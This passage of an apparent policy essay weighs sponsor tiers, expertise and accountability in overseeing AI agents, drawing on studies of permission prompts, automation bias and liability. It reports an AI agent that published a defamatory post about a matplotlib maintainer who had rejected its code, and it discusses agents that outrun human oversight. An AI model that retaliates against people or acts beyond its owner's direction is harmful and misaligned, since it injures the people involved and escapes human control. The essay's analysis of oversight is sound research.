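Chiara Farronato and colleagues examined quality more directly in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, using data from an online marketplace for home improvements. Customers gave much more attention to prices and reviews than to licences. Where state rules were stricter, competition was lower and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

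Licensing has a better record where mistakes kill people and customers can't easily judge the work. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, by Mark Anderson and colleagues, studied laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring midwives to be licensed reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

The history of licensing also supports the suspicion that insiders make rules that favour them. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board when it ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by members of the occupation it regulates isn't immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. When states introduce stricter requirements for an occupation, they often exempt people already in it, much as Ghostty exempts its maintainers from its AI rules.

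The comparison suggests treating AI privileges differently depending on the danger. A maintainer can inspect a bug fix, so a tier for ordinary code needs to save a lot of reviewing time to justify the disadvantage to newcomers. Using a model that can break into a hospital's network is more like midwifery, because the people who would be harmed can't check who is using it.

Tiers may also do less harm than licensing. Working without a licence is usually illegal, while a programmer whom Ghostty turns away can publish a modified copy of the program. A company that can't get a restricted model doesn't have that option, though it may find a weaker model elsewhere.

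### How defenders of tiers reply

Defenders of tiers think that critics are comparing tiers with open access that no longer exists, and that a newcomer who has to ask for a vouch is better off than one who can't contribute at all. A project overwhelmed by strangers may shut them all out, as PocketBase and Joplin did for a time. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that Godot gave no issue a beginner label for 17 months, during which it changed its guidelines to reduce spam.

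This is a strong reply if the alternative is closing the project. But a project can also limit the queue without deciding whom to trust, as Jaeger does. Hora and colleagues cite another project, the AI programming tool Kilo Code, which asks all contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time.

Another reply is that objective checks can admit more people than personal invitations do, as when Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual applicants. An identity check doesn't depend on whom the applicant knows, though it excludes people who lack the right documents. Outsiders can't tell how many more people such checks admit, because AI companies don't publish their refusals.

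Objective criteria can also restore insiders' head start. Anthropic accepts recent credit for discovering a software flaw from testing firms, which is a fair test of skill and doesn't require a personal introduction. But the number of flaws is limited, and firms with better models will probably find them first. Anthropic lessens the problem by including Mythos in every tier.

### What makes a ladder instead of a closed club

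When criteria are published, newcomers know what to work towards and outsiders can check whether insiders meet the same standard. For example, anyone can check whether a contributor has reached Godot's threshold of four accepted changes. But people can use AI to meet a simple target like this, such as by splitting one small correction into four. A project could therefore publish a minimum standard and still refuse people who meet it, as long as it gives a reason.

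The route also has to be open to people with no contacts. Ghostty's is partly open in this way, because any newcomer can publicly ask for a vouch, though a maintainer still has to answer. A test would depend less on goodwill. A project could give applicants ten AI-written changes, some with deliberate faults, and admit those who find enough of the faults. This would also be a better measure of the skills a sponsor needs than a count of accepted changes.

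An appeal, like those hospitals offer clinicians, is most useful when someone other than the original decision-maker hears it. An AI company that invites a rejected customer to reapply may repeat its mistake. Appeals are especially important for denouncement lists that several projects share.

If privileges expire, insiders have to prove themselves again. Hospitals regularly review the privileges they grant, whereas Apache projects traditionally hold that merit doesn't expire, so a person can keep commit rights long after losing touch with the code. Expiry would free places and remove people who had become careless. It wouldn't have helped Ben, because Ana would win renewal every time with her larger output. To help Ben, the project would have to compare error rates instead of totals, or stop limiting the number of places.

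It is not known whether these features let more newcomers in. Hora and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how restrictions on new contributors affect legitimate ones, or whether projects can sustain those restrictions. A project could start to find out by recording how many newcomers apply, how many it accepts and how many still contribute a year later, then comparing the figures from before and after it changes its rules.

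## Whether experienced sponsors catch more of the AI's mistakes

A sponsor may be good at getting useful work out of an AI agent, by knowing what to ask for and correcting it along the way, without being good at noticing when it has left a fault in its work or is about to do something dangerous. People who expect experienced sponsors to catch more of the AI's mistakes often conflate these two skills. There is good evidence that knowledge of the task helps people direct an agent, but the evidence on whether it helps them notice mistakes is thinner and more mixed.

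### Directing an AI agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Other classifiers judged whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure, *verified success*, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or code that the user saved to the project.

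In sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. Expertise also helped in sessions where something went wrong, such as a test failing. Novices reached verified success in 4% of those sessions and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

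A user's occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps only because they more often told Claude they had got what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success.

A job title is a poor basis for a sponsor tier. By Anthropic's definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce is an expert at that task. A company that gave extra privileges to every senior engineer would favour the wrong person for the bookkeeping script. Hospitals avoid this mistake by granting privileges for named procedures. The results also suggest that the required level of expertise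 should be fairly low, because most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. A project that admitted only experts would turn away many people who do almost as well.

Part of the gap may come from the method, because a user who asks Claude to run the tests both looks more expert and produces the evidence that counts as success. A successful session also doesn't guarantee safe code, since code can pass its tests and still have a security hole. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards.

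Experts also give themselves more to check. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. And people supervise less closely as they get used to the tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), while people who had used it about ten times did so in 5%.

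Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the increase is probably because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for stopping a dangerous action. Higher interruption rates are therefore good evidence that experienced users pay attention to the work, but weak evidence that they catch the most serious mistakes.

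### Finding a fault that the tests miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested detection more directly. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six functions. Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks, which participants knew covered only the basics. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks and code that visibly failed the checks for two others. For the remaining two, its code passed the checks but broke a written requirement, so participants could find the fault only by reading the code closely or running their own tests.

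Beginners found and fixed 17% of these hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so even the advanced group left more than two in five unfixed. The large gap between the groups is the closest available evidence for the maintainers' view. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and all of them rated their own ability, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

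People who often handed multi-step jobs to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did. If that holds more widely, how much someone has used AI tools would be the wrong basis for a project to grant privileges.

A sponsor's confidence is not much use for judging whether they caught the AI's mistakes either. When participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time spent on the task was a better sign. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

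Individual participants were also inconsistent, with 16 of the 36 catching one of their two hidden faults and missing the other. People found half of the hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a task fail makes people more alert for a few minutes.

Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier solutions. The improvement was more than half the size of the gap between beginners and advanced programmers, though practice may explain some of it. Participants were about as confident as before. Before sorting sponsors into tiers, a project could try telling all of them which mistakes they had missed.

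### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have run more experiments comparing experienced and inexperienced people, although these mostly test advice about a diagnosis rather than actions by an agent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

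Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast cases, some with a deliberately wrong estimate of the cancer risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

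| Task | Measure | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms** | Correct ratings when the AI was right, then when it was wrong | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| **Written breast cases** | Correct decisions about what to do next when the AI was right, then when it was wrong | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |
| **Brain scans** | Scans rated as clear without the AI, then with its false alarm | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

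Experience helped protect people from the AI's mistakes in all three experiments, but to widely varying degrees. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half the cases when the AI was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, likewise found that wrong AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

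The trainees who resisted the wrong risk estimates had more years of training, but all of them had also completed a rotation in breast imaging. The experiment can't separate the two, so practice at the particular task, rather than years of training, may explain their resistance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues don't think training level alone would be a sufficient safeguard.

Experience made little difference when the AI's mistakes were obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The researchers scripted a supposed AI system's recommendations for doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, making some dangerously high or low. Doctors with under five years' experience in intensive care would have stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and more senior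 doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The junior doctors also wanted a second opinion much more often, about 70% of the time compared with 28% for the seniors. If asking for help counts as catching the mistake, the juniors caught 94% and the seniors 91%. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit of a senior sponsor by giving a junior sponsor quick access to a senior doctor. This takes up the senior doctor's time, and some of the caution is unnecessary, since the doctors in the experiment also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

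### Noticing a dangerous command

A permission prompt gives its reader less information than a patient's chart does, and it usually appears in the middle of other work, among dozens of harmless prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic action classifier, which has replaced most of its prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

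The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because people who click through quickly get there sooner.

The result probably applies to many ordinary users, who approve nearly every prompt. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, so the result doesn't show whether they would have been more careful if they had to answer for the damage. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which if anything should have made them more alert. Anthropic sells the product that did well in the comparison.

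Anthropic didn't compare senior testers with junior ones, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for sponsor tiers. The 13.6% is an average, and experienced maintainers could be well above it. A survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, gives some reason to doubt that they are. Only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. More than 40% of respondents had worked in IT for over ten years, though the published answers aren't broken down by experience.

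People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the seven, slightly more than the 54% an automatic reviewer blocked. But they faced only 18 prompts, about everyday matters, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the user's request, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

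Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance to allow a type of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but the rules still cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. So cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people judge the remaining ones better.

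Sponsors may catch more mistakes if they are asked to review plans as well as individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command, and a sponsor who knows the project well has more to contribute when reviewing a plan.

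### What a better reviewer would add to the automatic check

Most organisations that use an agent with an automatic check need to know how much a person would add to the check. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught six of those, so adding human approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the commands that the check missed, but they stopped six. Some commands seem to be hard for both people and the classifier to recognise. An experienced sponsor is therefore useful mainly for catching what the check misses, and a good overall catch rate doesn't show that they can do this.

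| Share of the check's 116 misses that a person catches | Dangerous commands that pass both | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the testers' rate) | 110 | 89.6% |
| 10% (twice the testers' rate) | 104 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 58 | 94.5% |
| 90% | 12 | 98.9% |

Doubling the human catch rate would stop only six more commands. To make a substantial difference, a sponsor would have to catch about half of the dangerous commands that the check misses. The advanced programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught slightly more than half of the hidden faults in code, but they had one short function to examine and no time limit.

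Review time also matters. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt, reviewing 1,053 dangerous commands means reading about a million prompts, which takes roughly 1,460 hours. In that time, reviewers like the testers would catch six commands that the check had missed, at about 240 hours each. A sponsor who caught half of the misses would need about 25 hours for each one, or about 300 hours if catching that many took a full minute per prompt. Almost nothing would justify that much time except a command as harmful as one that would wipe a hospital's records.

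On these numbers, a project that keeps the check running loses very little by letting a trusted sponsor switch off the prompts. It would lose almost as little by letting newcomers do so, because ordinary reviewers add so little to the check. To justify reserving this privilege for trusted sponsors, the project would need evidence that they catch far more of the mistakes the check misses than the testers did, and nobody seems to have published any.

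### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Some companies may want experienced people to review other people's AI-assisted work as well as their own. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had introduced such a rule after a series of outages in its online shop. Junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes, according to the newspaper's account of an internal briefing note (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*).

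Amazon told Fortune that it had no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*), and called reports of such requirements false in its own statement. The company also said in the statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

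Other reports suggest that Amazon's managers were at least worried about AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior vice-president planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. These reports don't establish whether Amazon adopted the sign-off rule, considered and dropped it, or never intended it. If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a rule about AI-assisted code might not have prevented it, because the AI gave bad advice but supplied no code.

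The review time such a rule requires is easier to estimate. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior or mid-level ones, and those eight each submit five changes a week. If a careful review takes half an hour and the seniors split the work evenly, each senior spends ten hours a week on reviews. At Uber, according to Orosz, heavy users of AI tools submit 52% more pull requests than other engineers. If heavy AI use increased the eight engineers' output by the same proportion, they would submit about 61 changes a week, and each senior would need about 15 hours for reviews.

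If the seniors can still spare only ten hours each, they have 20 minutes for each change instead of 30. If one of them leaves, the other has ten minutes for each change. This is a risk when companies are cutting staff. Amazon laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026, though the published totals don't show how many of them reviewed code.

Suppose one change in 20 contains a hidden fault. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers caught 57% of faults and intermediate programmers caught 39%. If seniors and mid-level colleagues catch faults at those rates, senior sign-off would catch about one more fault every two weeks than mid-level sign-off, and would take about 60 hours of the seniors' time in those two weeks. That could be well worth the time for the checkout system, which one of Amazon's outages disabled for six hours, but probably not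 for a page that only the team uses.

A company could instead ask for more reviewers where a mistake would do the most damage. NDTV, citing a report in Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that covered 335 critical systems and required two reviews of each change. Two mid-level reviewers who each caught 39% of the faults would together catch about 63%, slightly more than one senior engineer would, if they didn't tend to miss the same ones. In practice they would tend to miss some of the same faults, so the company would do better to pick two people who know different parts of the system.

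## Whether being answerable makes sponsors more careful

A sponsor who can find a fault still has to look for it. People who favour identity checks and liability expect sponsors to look harder if they must answer for what they miss. A simple economic argument supports this expectation, and psychologists have tested it, though mostly with automation much older than language models.

### The incentive argument

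A sponsor who bears the full cost of an AI tool's mistakes should keep checking its work until another check would cost more than the harm it prevents. Another check is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the work still contains a fault, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *H* is the harm the fault would do, and *c* is the cost of the check. The American judge Learned Hand used a similar formula in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been negligent.

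Suppose one AI-written change in 200 has a fault that would cost $20,000, and each ten-minute check costs $15 and finds half of the remaining faults. The first check prevents $50 of expected harm, the second $25 and the third $12.50. The sponsor should therefore check twice, which leaves a fault in one change in 800.

But sponsors rarely pay for all the harm. In their calculation, *H* shrinks to the most they can pay, multiplied by the chance that anyone traces the harm to them. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

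| Situation | Value of the first check to everyone | Value to the sponsor | Checks worth making | Checks the sponsor makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor pays for all harm | $50 | $50 | 2 | 2 |
| Only one harm in four leads back to the sponsor | $50 | $12.50 | 2 | 0 |
| The harm is $20 million, but the sponsor can pay only $20,000 | $50,000 | $50 | 12 | 2 |
| Each check finds only a tenth of the faults | $10 | $10 | 0 | 0 |

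An organisation can address the problems in the middle two rows by verifying who the sponsor is, which makes harm easier to trace, and by requiring insurance, though the insurer must then care whether the sponsor checks. The problem in the last row is harder. A penalty ten times larger would make the sponsor start checking, but the first check would still miss nine faults in ten. Liability might instead help by persuading the sponsor to hire a better reviewer or not to use the AI for that job.

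The effort that checking takes affects how careful sponsors are as much as the penalty does. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that an AI system's explanations help only when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. When a company sets its engineers high output targets, every check makes those targets harder to meet, whatever the company's policy on responsibility.

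### Experiments with automated aids

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's bad advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

People who don't have to answer for their mistakes often miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and often follow its wrong instructions. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with a joystick, a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but they still missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students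 without an aid missed about 0.2 of those events. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still improved their performance over all 100 events, which is presumably why people come to rely on such aids.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added accountability to a similar task. Some students had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for something narrower, such as their response times. Those who answered for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who answered for speed did not. A software company that judges its engineers by how many changes they merge is therefore holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

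Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

The evidence from professional pilots is less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. That correlation doesn't establish that feeling accountable made them check more, since conscientious pilots may do both. The null result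 is also hard to interpret, because pilots already answer for their flying every day and the experimenter's demand may have added very little.

The pilots seem to me­ — and to anyone deciding how to treat experienced maintainers — the more relevant group.

They are much more like established sponsors than students are, and the experiment gives little reason to think a new accountability rule would change how established sponsors work.

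It is hard to find experiments that make some users of a language model answerable for its mistakes and compare them with users who aren't. An obvious next experiment would repeat Anthropic's test of permission prompts after telling half the testers that they would have to explain their approvals. For now, the case for accountability in work with AI agents rests on experiments with flight simulators and similar tasks.

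Those experiments also mostly studied people who expected to justify themselves to someone, not people who expected to pay. They therefore give some support to asking sponsors questions, but very little to making them sign an indemnity.

### Answering for the method or for the result

"Accountability" covers many arrangements. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied it for decades, told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, concluded that people think hardest when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision.

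A sponsor of AI-written code who knows in advance that a colleague will ask how she tested a change has a reason to test it. If the colleague asks only after the sponsor has merged the change, the sponsor may look for reasons why it was fine. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list increased defensiveness and continued investment in failing projects among the perverse effects of accountability that researchers have found.

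The review also distinguished *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they decided, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for the result. Laboratory experiments have tended to favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities better. One proposed explanation is that demanding good results adds stress without giving people guidance on how to achieve them.

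Patil and colleagues doubt that this carries over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people didn't know what method the evaluator wanted, so they had to think of one they could defend. Employees usually do know, and a programmer whose company requires a box marked "I have reviewed this code" can meet the requirement by just ticking it. Tone may matter too, because experimenters often asked people about their process in a friendly interview, while people who answered for outcomes sometimes just got a score or a bonus.

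In a much longer experiment, groups' averaged forecasts were most accurate when people answered for outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had 1,850 people forecast political events for ten months. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their method, or both. On an error scale from 0 (a perfect forecast) to 2, the averaged forecasts scored 0.28 in the accuracy group, 0.33 in the method group and 0.30 in the group that answered for both. The people who answered for their method wrote explanations that were more useful to others, though.

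A group without accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but its members weren't comparable with the main groups and received no feedback, so accountability may explain only part of the gap. The process score was also rather crude, with half based on other forecasters' ratings and half on signs of activity, such as how many links a person included. A better measure of method might have produced better forecasts.

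The forecasters learned the result of a question about three times a month. A sponsor who reviews bug fixes may get feedback nearly as often, so answering for results could work well there. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, and that a careful sponsor catches 60% of the dangerous ones while a careless sponsor catches 10%. The careless sponsor still has a 41% chance of a year without an accident, and the careful one has a 33% chance of at least one. An organisation that judged sponsors only by results would often punish the wrong person.

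Outcome accountability also invites manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at Heinz, the food company, earned bonuses for steady growth by changing the timing of shipments. A sponsor could similarly record the agent's mistakes as someone else's.

Accountability pressure does not necessarily make people better at telling good actions from bad ones. Tetlock and Mellers point out that when the evidence is ambiguous, analysts will make errors however strong the pressure is, and the pressure mainly affects which errors they make. A sponsor who answers only for damage will block many harmless actions, while one who answers only for delays will approve nearly everything. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate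 information. A junior engineer might similarly be more lenient with an AI agent that their manager is enthusiastic about.

### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect the reputations of an automated system and its maker by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent.

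A fatal crash in 2018 is a difficult case for the idea that being answerable makes people more careful. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She had the power to stop the car, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine for hours in case she had to intervene.

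A sponsor with a stop button can therefore still be a crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. The button gives them control only if they find out about the problem in time, understand it, and can stop the tool without being punished for the resulting delay. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule meets these conditions fairly well, because the person who signs can review the AI's code for as long as they like and nothing happens until they submit it. Microsoft's agent sponsors are in a weaker position, because they can disable an agent but may not hear about a mistake until after the agent has acted. For example, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 2,880 actions while its sponsor slept for eight hours.

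Companies already see this problem. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees said organisations can find it difficult to maintain human oversight of each agent they deploy, and some feared agents that kept giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to shut them down. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance services, so they have an interest in the demand they describe. Still, sponsors need automatic blocking if they are to control the agents they are blamed for, because it stops an agent while its sponsor is away.

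People can also shift blame onto the machine. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that automation can act as a "moral buffer", letting people feel that the machine made the decision. A sponsor could then be held fully responsible for an accident without having felt any responsibility beforehand.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. It was responding to an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him as prejudiced (Willison 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

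Shambaugh investigated in a series of posts on The Shamblog titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Activity records in the series show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. At that point nobody had come forward as its owner.

The owner wrote to Shambaugh anonymously a few days later. According to The Shamblog, the owner called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent with OpenClaw, a free program for autonomous agents, on an isolated virtual machine, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When it reported comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

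The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. They published the instructions that shaped its personality, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they offered Shambaugh a conditional apology. The account later went quiet.

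Most of this relies on the word of an anonymous person who had good reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. He found some clues to the owner's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. The public still doesn't know who the owner is.

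Unlike people in a moral crumple zone, this owner had control. The owner could have read the post before it went out or switched the agent off at any time, but had no reason to, since almost nothing could happen to them. In the incentive formula, their chance of being traced was close to zero.

Sponsor tiers at matplotlib wouldn't have prevented the attack, though. The project had already refused the agent's code, and the agent didn't need matplotlib's permission to publish on its own website. Only someone outside the project, such as the company hosting the website or the code, could have linked the agent to a person. Shambaugh therefore calls for rules on operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms would have to enforce. Such rules would still miss agents that run on people's own computers with openly available models, unless those agents need an account somewhere.

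*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a remedy for agents whose owners nobody can find. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, and a court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software. This would stop a harmful agent, but it would make the owner more careful only if the agent held something the owner would mind losing, and crabby-rathbun seems to have had little beyond replaceable accounts.

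One reader of Shambaugh's blog proposed charging AI agents $100 for each submission. A deposit that the project returned for honest work would encourage checking more than a fee would. If half of an agent's submissions were bad and a $15 check found half of those, each check would save the owner an average of $25 in lost deposits. But if the fault occurred only once in 200 changes, the same check would save an average of only 25 cents. Deposits could therefore discourage careless bulk submissions but not rare, serious mistakes, and they would keep out newcomers who can't spare the money.

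### From assigning blame to encouraging care

In the best-supported kind of accountability, someone who understands the work tells the sponsor in advance that they will ask how the sponsor checked it, and the sponsor answers for accuracy instead of speed. Accountability for results also has support where results arrive quickly and often. Existing schemes vary a lot in how closely they match either kind.

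| Arrangement | What the sponsor has to do | Probable effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty's rule for outsiders | Explain the change without help from AI | Good, because a maintainer who knows the code can ask questions |
| The Linux kernel's sign-off | Review the AI's code and certify it | Good if reviewers ask about the review; otherwise signing may become a habit |
| OpenAI's uncapped liability | Pay for misuse of the organisation's account | Untested, and weak if the organisation can't pay or its staff don't know the terms |
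| Microsoft's automatic naming of a sponsor | Be on record as answerable for the agent | Small, unless someone asks the sponsor about the agent |

An organisation shouldn't count the last two arrangements as oversight, or give an agent more freedom because of them, until there is evidence that they change what sponsors do beforehand.

Ghostty is the most awkward case in the table, because its maintainers don't have to explain their changes. A project could correct this with little effort by picking a few of each maintainer's AI-assisted changes at random and asking the maintainer how they had checked them. If a maintainer merged 50 such changes a month and had to explain two, at ten minutes each, the explanations would take 20 minutes a month, and the maintainer wouldn't know in advance which two would be picked.

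## Whether a good track record can be relied on

Ghostty excuses its maintainers from explaining their AI-assisted changes because of their track record. A good record is evidence, but only weak evidence about rare disasters, and it becomes weaker when the work or the AI system changes.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a sponsor's AI tool completes 30 tasks without a failure. A tool that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of such a run. By convention, statisticians rule out only those failure rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For *n* independent tasks, the highest failure rate *f* that they can't rule out is the solution of

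(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches about 30. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

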